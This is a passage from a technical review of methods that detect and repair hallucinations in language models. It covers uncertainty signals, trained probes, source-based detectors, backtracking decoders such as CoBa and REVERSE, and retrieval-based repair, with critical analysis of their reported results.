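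SAR and Focus use more of the context. SAR multiplies each token's negative log-probability by how much the sentence's meaning changes when the token is removed. Focus scores only keywords, adjusts the probabilities for how common each word is, and adds part of the scores of earlier tokens that the model attended to. Passing scores forward helps detect errors late in a sentence, where models tend to be overconfident, but Yeh and colleagues found that it can also penalise correct words.

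Some of Focus's advantage probably comes from the way the dataset counts entities. Nouns were hallucinated 33.6% of the time and numbers 36.2%, compared with 11.7% for prepositions and similar words. A method that scores every non-keyword as zero therefore ranks many correct items properly without measuring uncertainty about them.

Two features of the test may understate how well uncertainty locates errors. Yeh and colleagues averaged the token scores within each entity, which dilutes a signal concentrated in one token. They also tried 17 models, none of which had written the biographies. The choice among these models mattered little compared with the choice of signal.

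### Probes trained on labelled names and dates

Obeso and colleagues trained their probes directly on marked errors. They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for factual answers, and added about ten times as many prompts, including requests for biographies, citations and legal cases. To get many checkable items, they asked the models to include as many names, numbers and dates as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer and looked them up on the web. The team trained the probes for the two main models on about 25,000 labelled answers.

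Each probe reads the activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The training penalty has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \text{BCE}\left(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probe's score for token $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a hallucinated item and 0 otherwise. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is $-\ln p$ when the label is 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is 0. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest, because most tokens lie outside entities. The left-hand sum includes every token, while the right-hand sum, the span-max loss, includes only the highest-scoring token in each entity $s$. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from all tokens to these highest-scoring ones.

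In the earlier example, the probe gave "Aar" 0.30 and "hus" 0.75. Since Aarhus is wrong, the token-by-token penalties are 1.20 and 0.29 before weighting, which pushes both scores up. The span-max penalty is only 0.29, because one high score is enough. If Aarhus had been correct, the span-max penalty would have been 1.39, and the probe could reduce it only by keeping both scores low. The span-max loss therefore allows for labels that are longer than the error, and it doesn't require the probe to mark every token of a wrong name.

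Obeso and colleagues also trained LoRA probes, which add small trainable matrices to the model's layers so that the activations become more informative. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with recall at a false positive rate of 10%. HealthBench is a set of medical prompts that the researchers kept out of training.

| Signal | LongFact: AUC | Recall | HealthBench: AUC | Recall | TriviaQA: AUC | Recall |
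|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 24% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% | 0.98 | 95% |

Entropy does much better on the short answers of TriviaQA, where it reached an AUC of 0.94 with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. This is probably because a trivia question determines what the answer is about, so most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the fact. In a long answer, some of the uncertainty is also about what to mention and how to phrase it. Probes trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. A detector's success on trivia is therefore weak evidence that it can find errors in a biography.

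The long-answer test was easier than the task an editor faces, because the labelling system had already marked the entities and the researchers scored only those. The AUC of 0.90 therefore measures how well the probe separates wrong names and dates from correct ones, and high scores on the words in between don't lower it. In new text, the software would have to find each entity's boundaries itself.

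The labels are also noisy. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. If the labelling system's rates on planted errors (80.6% recall, 15.8% false positives) also held for answers in which 20% of the entities were wrong, only 56% of the entities labelled as hallucinated would really be errors. Model answers differ from the Wikipedia passages used to measure those rates, so the true share could be higher or lower. Label errors can make a good probe look worse, because some of its correct predictions are counted as mistakes. And since "insufficient information" counts as hallucinated, a probe trained on these labels may partly learn to flag facts that are obscure but true.

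Errors of relation, such as reversing who studied under whom, are even harder to locate by scoring each name, because no single name is wrong. Like the labelling system, the probes sometimes flag the whole phrase. Obeso and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.87 to 0.88 on mathematics problems, which contain no suitable entities. But they judged each solution as a whole by its highest token score, so the result doesn't show that the probe finds the faulty step.

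The LoRA probes transferred well between models. When a probe trained on one model's answers was applied to another model's, its AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on the first model's answers. The model reading the text has no access to the uncertainty of the model that wrote it, so the probe must be relying largely on the text and on the reading model's knowledge of the subject. This is useful for repair because a separate open model could check text from a closed one.

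Unlike linear probes, LoRA probes can change what the model writes, because they add matrices to it. Obeso and colleagues reduce this effect by penalising differences between the outputs of the modified and original models. With a suitable penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's outputs stayed very close to the original model's, and the AUC was still 0.89.

### Errors against a supplied source

When a model writes from supplied documents, the detector can use those documents too. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) has an open model read the same answer twice, once with the documents and once without, then subtracts one set of activations from the other for each token. The documents should change a token's activations in a consistent way if they support it, and change them less if they don't.

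A token can also depend on the documents indirectly. If the model copies Varnholt's birth year from the entry and then calculates her age, the entry may have little direct influence on the age. CORTEX therefore takes an attention-weighted average of the changes at earlier answer tokens and subtracts it from the token's own change. A small trained classifier receives both the original change and the difference. A smoothing step then removes isolated high scores, on the assumption that neighbouring tokens usually have the same label.

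On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, CORTEX reached a token-level AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the reading model. The negative log-probability scored about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Snel and Oh's result explains much of this low score. The AUROC over all hallucinated tokens is the average of the AUROCs at each position in the span, weighted by the number of hallucinated tokens at that position. If the first token of a seven-token span scores 0.80 and the other six score 0.51, the overall AUROC is only 0.55. Furumai and colleagues also used reading models that mostly hadn't written the answers.

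Most of the improvement over token probability comes from using activations with labelled training data. SAPLMA, an older probe that reads the answer only with the documents present, scored 0.88 to 0.89. CORTEX's advantage is clearer in average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, where it scored 0.55 to 0.59 and SAPLMA scored 0.39 to 0.42. With one reading model, the smoothing step alone raised CORTEX's score from 0.53 to 0.59. Smoothing suits human annotations, which mark continuous spans, but it could also flag correct words next to an error. CORTEX can't check a biography written from memory, and it may flag a true statement that the documents don't contain.

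Another approach compares the text with the evidence directly. *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) breaks each sentence into facts that become more specific one step at a time. If an answer places enoki cultivation in northern China but the source supports only "China", the method first checks "cultivated in China", which passes, and then "cultivated in northern China", which fails. It flags the added word, "northern", which is close to what an editor needs. On HalluEntity, the method's area under the precision-recall curve was 15.3 points higher than the strongest earlier detector's.

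Human disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure localisation. Two annotators marked errors in 100 long answers for Rykov and colleagues. They agreed on about 80% of characters, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.58. After the annotators' differences had been settled, the automatic labelling system reached an F1 of 0.87 against their labels for identifying sentences that contained an error, but only 0.57 for marking the spans that were wrong.

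Uncertainty from repeated samples is less useful when the error is a claim that the supplied text doesn't support. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) tested six open models and found that semantic entropy worked for errors of world knowledge but generally failed for unsupported claims of this kind. Many of the questions about supplied text had no answer in the passage, and a model can invent the same answer every time, so that its samples agree. Measuring the model's attention to the input worked better.

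Agnimo and colleagues found a similar difference when they ranked whole responses with their 46 signals. On short factual questions, every family of signals had an average AUROC above 0.5, but on RAGTruth most were close to 0.5. For Llama-2-13B, the best predictor on RAGTruth was the length of the response, with an AUROC of 0.75. Long responses have more room for errors, and the share of responses with at least one error rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Length can't show where an error is, so a signal that ranks whole responses well may not locate errors well.

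The ranking of the signals also changed with the task. For a given model, rankings on different tasks were almost unrelated, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.09 to 0.13 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). Agnimo and colleagues recommend testing a signal on the intended task before using it and propose span-level tests as future work.

### Confident errors

The main objection to using uncertainty for repair is that a model can be wrong without being uncertain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, asked ChatGPT whether 3691 is a prime number. It repeatedly said no and gave false divisors such as 7 and 13, so a check based on repeated sampling would rate the answer as reliable. But when they reworded the question, for example by asking whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, ChatGPT correctly said yes.

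Their method therefore compares answers to several rewordings of the question, and also answers from a second model. On two sets of open-ended questions, it raised the AUROC by 13.8 and 6.7 points over plain resampling, to 88.0% and 77.2%. It reached 99.4% on questions about prime numbers, but the correct answer to every question in that set was yes. A model that tends to answer yes to reworded questions would do well there even if it couldn't identify primes. The researchers also found the opposite problem, where ChatGPT's original answer was correct and the new samples were wrong. Disagreement among the samples would then lead an editor to change a correct statement.

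Token probabilities can be misleading too. *RePPL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B answered "Who owns Perplexity?" with the false name "Jascha Stoever" and assigned it high probability. The paper's method also measures how much the influence of each word in the question varies across ten sampled answers. Combining this measure with token probability gave an AUC of 0.84 for this model over four question sets, compared with 0.74 for token probability alone. These figures are for whole answers, so they don't show whether the method marks the right word.

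Misleading documents can produce many confident errors. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had a language model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible falsehoods. They sampled 15 answers per question from each of three models, with and without the altered passages. On questions that a model had mostly answered correctly until it saw the false passage, the uncertainty of its wrong answers tended to match or fall below that of its earlier correct ones. The comparison uses only the most confident tokens in each answer, so uncertainty could have risen in the others.

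Whether an answer that repeats a false source counts as a hallucination depends on the standard. The answer is faithful to the source, and the model's confidence may be a reasonable measure of that faithfulness. But low uncertainty is still a problem for someone who wants the truth, because nothing prompts them to check. The same problem can arise when text is repaired with retrieved evidence. If the search returns a page that wrongly lists Aalborg as Varnholt's birthplace, the rewritten sentence may look more certain than the original.

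Probes detect some confident errors that token probability misses. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on questions without added passages. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60, while a probe that averaged activations over several tokens had 0.73 to 0.76. On TriviaQA the two were nearly equal. One would expect this if the model gives popular misconceptions a high probability because they are common, while its activations still carry some information about whether they are true.

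An editor that relies on an uncertainty signal can't fix the errors that the signal misses. For Llama-3.3-70B on LongFact, 70% of the labelled errors had an entropy below the threshold that flags one correct entity in ten. Even an editor that fixed every flagged error and never damaged correct text would leave all of these in place. With the LoRA probe, it would leave 28% of the labelled errors.

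## Decoding experiments that back up and generate again

Software can also use the signals described so far while a model is still writing. When a score passes a threshold, the software deletes a few tokens and has the model continue differently. The methods in this section use only the model and its input, which may be a question, a document to summarise or an image, and don't look anything up. They can therefore succeed only if the model already gives a correct continuation a reasonable probability, or if it can finish the sentence without the doubtful claim.

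### Steering the search away from uncertainty

The first experiments built on beam search. Instead of writing one text, beam search keeps the $B$ most probable unfinished texts, extends each with every possible token, and again keeps the best $B$. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from each text's score:

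$$\text{score}(y) = \ln p(y \mid x) - \lambda\, u(y \mid x)$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger. To compute $u$, they trained five copies of the model and split the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the separate predictions, which is high when every copy spreads its probability over many tokens. Epistemic uncertainty is the rest, which is high when each copy puts most of its probability on one token but that token differs between copies.

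With one image-captioning model, the strongest penalty on epistemic uncertainty cut the share of hallucinated objects from 5.5% to 3.6%. The captions also mentioned fewer objects overall (6,493 instead of 7,328), so they contained about 170 fewer hallucinated objects and 670 fewer correct ones. Penalising aleatoric uncertainty worked worse. At the strongest setting, 28% of the captions were generic, such as a statement that there was no image to describe. In a second task, describing data from tables, human raters judged 79% of outputs faithful with no penalty, 84% with a moderate penalty and 80% with a stronger one. Fluency fell as the penalty increased. The raters saw only 100 outputs per setting, so these differences could be due to chance.

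This method can choose only among texts the search has kept. King, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, added a way for the search to back up. They had noticed that summaries of football transfers usually follow a fixed pattern. In a sample of 43 from the training data, 88% gave the player's position, although the articles often don't mention it. A model trained on such summaries learns to name a position and fills in a common one, such as "midfielder".

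The PINOCCHIO method runs up to eight checks on each candidate token. A token passes if the model's entropy is low, if the model is attending to similar words in the source, or if the word is very common. When every leading candidate fails, it deletes the last token from each text in the beam, bars the rejected paths and searches again. If it backs up too often, it gives no summary.

Human raters judged 42% of PINOCCHIO's news summaries fully consistent with the source, compared with 29% for ordinary beam search. For descriptions of scientific concepts, the shares were 40% and 21%. But PINOCCHIO's shares exclude the cases it skipped, which were about a quarter of the total. The number of fully consistent news summaries rose only from about 81 to 89, so most of the increase in their share came from skipping. For the scientific concepts, the number rose from 56 to 82, an increase that can't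 be due to skipping.

### CoBa and the sentence that cannot end well

CoBa, short for "correction with backtracking", applies the same idea without requiring a beam. Liu and colleagues learned of PINOCCHIO only after finishing their work and expect the two methods to perform similarly. CoBa works as follows:

1. The model proposes the next token, by greedy decoding or by sampling.
2. The software flags the token if its probability is below a threshold, set at 0.2 for the model Flan-T5 and 0.3 for LLaMA.
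3. An optional second test compares the token's embedding, a vector that represents it, with the embeddings of all tokens in the source document. The software flags the token if even the nearest one is too far away. The cosine-distance threshold is 0.5 for Flan-T5 and 0.9 for LLaMA.
4. The software deletes a flagged token, records that it may not follow this particular beginning again, and looks for an alternative that passes.
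5. If no alternative passes, it deletes the preceding token too and looks for an alternative there.
6. After ten times as many steps as the maximum summary length, it gives up and writes the summary by greedy decoding without checks. The maximum was 200 tokens, so the limit was 2,000 steps. With moderate thresholds, fewer than 3% of the summaries reached it.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a document about life with a dog. Suppose that after "I live" the model gives "in" a probability of 0.50 and "with" 0.30, so greedy decoding takes "in". The most likely places might then be "New York" at 0.12 and "Munich" at 0.10. Because no candidate reaches 0.2, the software deletes "in", blocks it from following "I live", and takes "with". The document makes "my dog" a likely continuation, so the summary reads "I live with my dog" instead of "I live in New York".

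The threshold leaves the search few tokens to choose from. Because the probabilities at a position add up to 1, at most five tokens can reach 0.2 and at most three can reach 0.3. With greedy decoding and no distance test, there is never a substitute at the flagged position, because if the most likely token is below the threshold, all the others are too. The software then has to change an earlier word.

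CoBa therefore often repairs a sentence by removing the need for the missing fact. In another example, the greedy summary of a film review names the reviewer as John Sutter, who does not appear in the document. CoBa's version says the newspaper reviews "Looper" by Rian Johnson, who directed the film. The rewording starts several words before the false name, and "by" now introduces the director instead of the reviewer.

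CoBa would leave the Varnholt sentence unchanged because "Aarhus", with a probability of 0.40, passes the threshold. It would back up only if no city passed, and then it would probably write something other than a birthplace. The distance test wouldn't help with a biography written from memory, because there is no source document. Even in summarisation, that test can remove true statements. For example, it deleted "United" from "Scunthorpe United" because the article called the football club only "Scunthorpe".

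### How much of the gain is undone sampling noise?

Liu and colleagues used three collections of news articles and measured faithfulness mainly with AlignScore, a trained model that rates from 0 to 1 how well a source supports a text. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

| Model and decoding | Articles | Without CoBa | CoBa | CoBa with distance test |
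|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, greedy | Newsroom | 0.765 | 0.821 | 0.865 |
| | XSum | 0.723 | 0.752 | 0.791 |
| | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.840 | 0.869 | 0.884 |
| Flan-T5, nucleus sampling | Newsroom | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.857 |
| | XSum | 0.545 | 0.730 | 0.772 |
| | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.706 | 0.857 | 0.872 |
| LLaMA, greedy | Newsroom | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.729 |
| | XSum | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.805 |
| | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.759 |

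The largest gains come with sampling, but most of the improvement only offsets the harm done by sampling. On Newsroom, CoBa raised the score by 0.164, while switching to greedy decoding alone would have raised it by 0.129, or 79% as much. The figure is 89% on CNN/Daily Mail and 96% on XSum. In these cases, CoBa mainly replaces low-probability tokens that sampling happened to pick. A rule against sampling any token with a probability below 0.2 might achieve much of this without backing up, but the baselines did not include one.

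The greedy results isolate the effect of backing up more cleanly. Greedy decoding doesn't sample, so there are no unlucky draws to undo, and without the distance test it makes no substitutions at the flagged position. The gains of 0.056 on Newsroom and 0.029 on the other two collections must therefore come from backing up. The distance test adds more, but some of that may reflect copying, because the test favours words that are in the source or close to those words, which is likely to raise a score that measures support by the source.

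With LLaMA, the gains from plain CoBa were only 0.014, 0.002 and 0.003. Liu and colleagues say this is because LLaMA's summaries were more faithful to begin with, which left less to repair. Their AlignScores support this only on XSum. On the other two collections, LLaMA started below Flan-T5 and still gained little. Its summaries were much longer, which makes the starting scores hard to compare and may also dilute the effect of correcting one phrase. LLaMA may also have given its wrong words probabilities above the threshold, in which case CoBa would have left them alone. Both models are several generations old. If newer models are also confident in most of what they write, their gains from CoBa would probably be closer to LLaMA's than to Flan-T5's.

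### Learning when to go back

In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on token probabilities because these are often poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the model is right, and because they don't show where to resume writing. REVERSE, their method for vision-language models (which take images as well as text), uses a trained signal instead.

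The researchers taught the models to write markers around phrases that an image can confirm or contradict. One marker opens the phrase, and one of two others closes it as "confident" or "unconfident". The training data contained 6.8 million question-and-answer turns. In 2.9 million of them, simple rules or GPT-4o-mini had altered a correct answer to make it wrong. The training loss excludes the words inside wrong phrases, so the models learn to mark such phrases without learning to write them.

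At the end of each phrase, the software checks the probability of the "unconfident" marker at the preceding tokens. For two of the three models, it backs up if that probability exceeds 0.003. The threshold is low because the marker's probability usually stays low even when the phrase is a hallucination. The software returns to the end of the last confident phrase and resamples, raising the temperature a little each time. After ten failed attempts, it goes back to the last sentence boundary, in case the error began earlier. After 50 attempts in total, it keeps the text and adds a warning. Unlike CoBa, it doesn't ban the deleted words, because they often include harmless ones such as "a" and "the". It also adds a hint to the prompt that lists the phrases that may be wrong.

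Wu and colleagues added the parts one at a time to LLaVA-v1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and had it describe images from the AMBER benchmark. The object error rate in the table, called CHAIR, is roughly the percentage of mentioned objects that are not in the image. Coverage is the percentage of the image's objects that the description mentions.

| Version | Object error rate | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucination |
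|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4% |
| With marker training | 7.2 | 53.2 | 36.3% |
| With resampling too | 6.0 | 51.0 | 30.5% |
| With the hint too | 6.0 | 52.2 | 30.4% |
| All parts, threshold ten times lower | 4.0 | 26.9 | 10.2% |

Training alone accounted for a third of the reduction in the object error rate, but resampling accounted for nearly all of the drop in the share of descriptions with a hallucination. With a threshold of 0.0003, only 10% of the descriptions contained a hallucination, but they mentioned about half as many of the objects in the images, which means much of that improvement comes from leaving objects out.

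The researchers also checked the descriptions in which the software backed up, and found no case where it had replaced a correct phrase with a hallucination. The damage rate was therefore zero, though this doesn't count correct phrases that disappeared without being replaced.

On HaloQuest, a set of difficult questions about images, REVERSE raised the same model's accuracy from 22.6% to 30.7%. The gains came from questions with a false premise (17.1% to 31.8%) and questions that the image could not answer (10.7% to 26.9%). On visually hard but answerable questions, accuracy fell from 39.5% to 31.5%. Part of the gain may not come from resampling, because the method often gave an empty answer to unanswerable questions, and the software then prompted the model to point out the false premise or the missing information.

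### Rewriting a span and keeping the rest

CoBa and REVERSE discard everything after the point they return to. Two methods from 2026 rewrite a short span and keep the text that follows it.

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, score each candidate token by combining its probability with a measure of how well it fits the preceding text:

$$F_t = 0.6 \cos(\mathbf{h}_t, \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{<t}) + 0.4\, p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

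Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the activation vector for the candidate, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{<t}$ is the average vector of the tokens accepted so far, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A token passes if $F_t$ is at least 0.4. If the cosine is 0.80 for both Aarhus and Odense, Aarhus scores 0.64 and Odense 0.60, so both pass. Any token with a cosine above 0.67 passes, however improbable it is. The cosine can help detect words that stray from the subject, but a wrong city fits the subject as well as the right one.

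The software groups the passing tokens into segments and scores each segment by combining the token scores, the smoothness of the activations from one token to the next, and the similarity to the input. It keeps segments that score at least 0.75, discards those below 0.55, and tries to repair those in between. To repair a segment, it has the model rewrite the lowest-scoring token and one neighbour on each side to fit the surrounding text, up to three times. This three-token window is small compared with the hallucinated spans in Snel and Oh's data, which had a median length of six to eight tokens. A final stage assembles the segments into an answer, and can start again or reply that it cannot answer.

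On seven sets of questions, Token-Guard raised the average F1 of Llama-3.1-8B from 28.3 to 51.0, while the best competing method reached 34.7. F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer, so it reflects accuracy only indirectly. With Qwen3-8B, Token-Guard raised the average from 44.3 to 54.0, while the best competing method reached 45.8.

The local repair doesn't seem to be the main reason for the method's gains. Zhu and colleagues removed one component at a time on two of the question sets. F1 fell by 19 points without the token scores, by 12 without a prompt that told the model to rely on its input, and by 7 without segment scoring, the stage that includes the repair. The method did badly when a model with 3 billion parameters answered from the documents in RAGTruth. Its F1 was 15.7, compared with 32.7 for simply prompting the model to reason step by step. The researchers attribute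 this to the length of the documents.

*OmniConfess* (Rong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a different signal, for models that take text, images, audio and video. After the model completes its answer, the software removes one source of evidence at a time and recomputes the probability of every token in that answer. The answer must stay fixed because a new one written without the source might use different words, and the probabilities would no longer be comparable.

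For an answer based on one document, the calculation is short. Let $M$ be the logarithm of the written token's probability divided by that of the likeliest alternative. The document's contribution is $\kappa = M_{\text{with}} - M_{\text{without}}$, and the risk is

$$\rho = \max(0, -\kappa) + \max\big(0,\ \max(0, M_{\text{without}}) - \max(0, \kappa)\big).$$

The left-hand term is positive when the document makes the written token less likely relative to the alternative. The right-hand term is positive when the model already favoured the token without the document, and that preference is larger than the support the document adds. When there are several sources, another term measures support from irrelevant ones, such as an image when the question is about a sound.

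Suppose the Varnholt sentence is an answer based on an encyclopedia entry that correctly gives Odense. These invented probabilities show how the risk separates a wrong word from a supported one:

| Written token | With the entry: token, alternative | Without it: token, alternative | $\kappa$ | Risk $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aarhus" | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.25 | −0.30 | 0.89 |
| "botanist" | 0.80, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.25 | 3.00 | 0 |

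The entry moved the model towards Odense but not far enough, so "Aarhus" gets a high risk even though its probability is 0.40. CoBa's probability test would have accepted it. OmniConfess expands risky tokens to whole words, merges neighbouring ones into spans, and has the model rewrite each span using the original evidence and the measurements. It copies everything else word for word, which protects the rest of the answer but leaves unchanged any later sentence that depends on the error, such as one about a childhood on the Jutland coast.

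With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, overlap with the reference answers on RAGTruth rose from 38.3 to 55.6, but accuracy as graded by a language model rose only from 8.77 to 8.95 out of 10. The method seems mostly to have brought the wording closer to the reference there, without correcting many facts. On HaloQuest, graded accuracy improved more, from 7.16 to 8.65. Rong and colleagues point out that a model can depend on the right evidence and still misinterpret it. The method doesn't detect such errors because it measures only the dependence.

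### What the signal adds

An improvement after revision doesn't show that the uncertainty signal helped, because the model might have done as well by revising something at random. Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025) tested this in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*. Their software scores the uncertainty of a vision-language model's answer from four signals: token entropy, how widely the model's attention is spread over the image, disagreement among repeated samples, and hedging words such as "possibly". If the score is high, the software enlarges parts of the image that received little attention, asks the model about them, and revises the answer.

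They tested it on questions about whether an object is in an image. The absent objects they asked about often appear with the ones shown. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 75.9% correctly without revision, 77.2% with revision at random, and 80.6% with revision guided by uncertainty. The guidance accounted for 3.4 of the 4.7 points gained. With 3,000 questions, a difference of this size is unlikely to be chance, but the test covers only one model and a yes-or-no task. The method also can't correct errors of interpretation, such as describing a walking person as running, because enlarging the image provides no new evidence.

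Rong and colleagues compared two signals for guiding revision under the same budget for corrections. Using the model's confidence raised word overlap by 3.95 points and graded accuracy by 0.58. Using dependence on the evidence raised them by 8.92 and 1.49. These last two figures are identical to the method's gains on HaloQuest, so the comparison probably covers only that dataset. The results suggest that confidence can help identify what needs revision, but less well than directly measuring what the evidence supports.

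Software can detect some failures in generated code, so experiments can also separate the decision to back up from the choice of how far to go. In *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, a 2026 study of rollback decoding, the decoder returns to earlier code when a failure is detected, and uncertainty only helps to choose how far back to go. The study tests the effect of uncertainty separately from the effect of rollback, and includes alternatives with the same budget.

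### What backing up costs

The methods differ widely in their signals and in the computation they need:

| Method | Signal | Main comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-aware beam search | The models' own entropy and disagreement | Ordinary beam search | Training and running five models |
| PINOCCHIO | The model's own entropy and attention, plus word frequency | Ordinary beam search | Extra search steps, no training |
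| CoBa | The model's own token probability, optionally distance to the source | Greedy decoding, sampling, two other decoding methods | Up to ten times the maximum length in steps, no training |
| REVERSE | Trained marker | Original model, other decoding and training methods, a separate verifier | Training on 1.3 million samples, then up to 50 attempts |
| Token-Guard | The model's own token probability and activations | Original model, step-by-step prompting, search methods | 113 seconds per answer, against 10 for step-by-step prompting |
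| OmniConfess | Change in the model's own probabilities when evidence is removed | Original model, search and other decoding methods | 4.8 seconds per RAGTruth answer, against 2.7 for the original model |
| Re-examining the image | The model's own entropy, attention and sample agreement, plus hedging words | Original model, random revision | About 8 seconds per answer, against 3 |

The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such comparisons need to give each method the same number of tokens or the same amount of time, because a method that can revisit an error gets more chances to correct it than one that generates text in a single pass. Few of the results above meet this standard. REVERSE's main comparisons, for example, include methods that generate each description only once.

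Token-Guard's strongest competitor with Llama-3.1-8B was guided decoding, in which the model evaluates its own partial answers during the search. Guided decoding took 119 seconds and generated about 15,300 tokens per answer, compared with 113 seconds and 12,100 tokens for Token-Guard. Token-Guard's higher F1 is therefore not simply a result of more computation. But it still needed about 16 times as many tokens as step-by-step prompting.

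CoBa was much faster than its strongest competitor, Lookahead, which drafts the rest of the summary for each of the five likeliest next tokens and scores the drafts for faithfulness. Lookahead took 108 hours to write 5,000 Newsroom summaries, or about 78 seconds each. CoBa with the distance test got a higher AlignScore (0.865, compared with 0.816) in less than a tenth of the time.

Backing up also depends on how the model stores the text so far. Most language models keep separate intermediate results for each token, so the software can drop the last few. Some newer models have linear-attention layers, which combine everything so far into one running state, and the software can't remove a single token from that state. *CLOSE* (2026), a method for vision-language models, handles this in Qwen3.5 by saving the state at each of the last 16 steps. In a test of 16 cases, generation from a restored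 state matched ordinary generation exactly for 30 tokens. Reprocessing the earlier input instead changed the continuation in three cases, because of small numerical differences. With only 16 saved steps, the software could fix a wrong name that it detects at once, but it often could not return to the start of a sentence, which REVERSE does after ten failed attempts.

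## Experiments that look up evidence for uncertain statements

Resampling rarely produces a fact that the model hasn't learned, so the methods in this section search for it instead. They use the uncertainty signal to choose what to look up, then write the replacement from the search results. Searching takes time, so a good signal could help by making the text more accurate or just by reducing the number of searches.

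### From a doubtful phrase to a repaired sentence

Varshney and colleagues built their method around GPT-3.5, which carries out most of the steps in response to short instructions. One of their examples is an article about Rick Mahler, a baseball pitcher:

1. The model writes one sentence, which says that Mahler was a Major League Baseball pitcher born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida.
2. The model lists the sentence's key concepts: "pitcher", "Major League Baseball", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida".
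3. The software scores each concept by the probability of its least likely token and selects the concepts with low scores.
4. The model turns each selected concept into a yes/no question, starting with the least certain. Here it asks whether Mahler was born in 1953 and whether he was born in Jupiter, Florida.
5. The software searches the web for each question, and the model answers from the results. The year passes and the birthplace fails.
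6. At the first failure, the model rewrites the sentence using the search results. The new version gives the birthplace as Austin, Texas.
7. The repaired sentence replaces the original in the prompt, and the model writes the next one.

The "no" in step 5 shows only that Jupiter is wrong. The replacement, Austin, comes from the search results. Because the model rewrites the whole sentence from these results, it can also fix errors that no question has tested. In another example, the model wrote that Mahler was born in San Diego in 1956, and the repair corrected both the city and the year.

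### How well the search and the repair worked

The researchers tested the method on the same 150 topics they had used to test their uncertainty scores, and again judged the first five sentences of each article themselves. The share of sentences with a hallucination fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. It fell from 56% to 18% with another model, Vicuna-13B, in a test of only ten topics. The topics all had long Wikipedia articles, so searches were more likely to succeed than they would be for obscure topics.

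A separate test measured how well the yes/no questions detect errors. It compared answers based on a web search with answers from the model's own knowledge:

| Basis of the answer | Wrong concepts flagged | Correct concepts flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 88% | 32% | 58% |
| The model's own knowledge | 46% | 25% | 48% |

The search made a large difference. However, the software in this test checked every concept, whatever its probability, so the 88% is the recall of the search, not of the uncertainty signal. If the software checks only uncertain concepts, it runs fewer searches, but it can't find more errors than this and will probably miss some. The articles had about 3.3 concepts per sentence, so checking all of them in five sentences would take about 16 searches.

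The repair test used the sentences that the web search had flagged. About 71 of every 100 contained a hallucination, and the repair fixed 41 of these, a success rate of 57.6%. It made about one of the other 29 sentences false, a damage rate of 3.06%. This low rate matters because the search wrongly flagged 48% of all correct sentences.

Many failed repairs corrected only part of a sentence. For example, the model wrote that the motorcycle racer Freddie Frith was born in London in 1929 and began racing in 1951. The repair corrected his birthplace to Grimsby and his birth year to 1909, but said his career started in 1935, the year he won a particular race. He began in 1930. A few repairs also changed the topic of the sentence.

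These rates allow a rough check on the main result. The search had a sentence-level recall of 86%, and the earlier formula for the error share after repair predicts that about 25% of sentences would remain wrong. The full method left 14.5% wrong, even though it checked only uncertain concepts. One possible explanation is that fixing a sentence early prevents errors in later ones.

### Does one false sentence lead to more?

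Varshney and colleagues looked for this effect in the original articles. From the second sentence to the fifth, most sentences were wrong if an earlier one contained a hallucination, and most were right if none did. They conclude that hallucinations cause further hallucinations, so they repair each sentence before the model writes the next. They argue that editing a finished article would come too late to prevent this, but they don't compare the two approaches.

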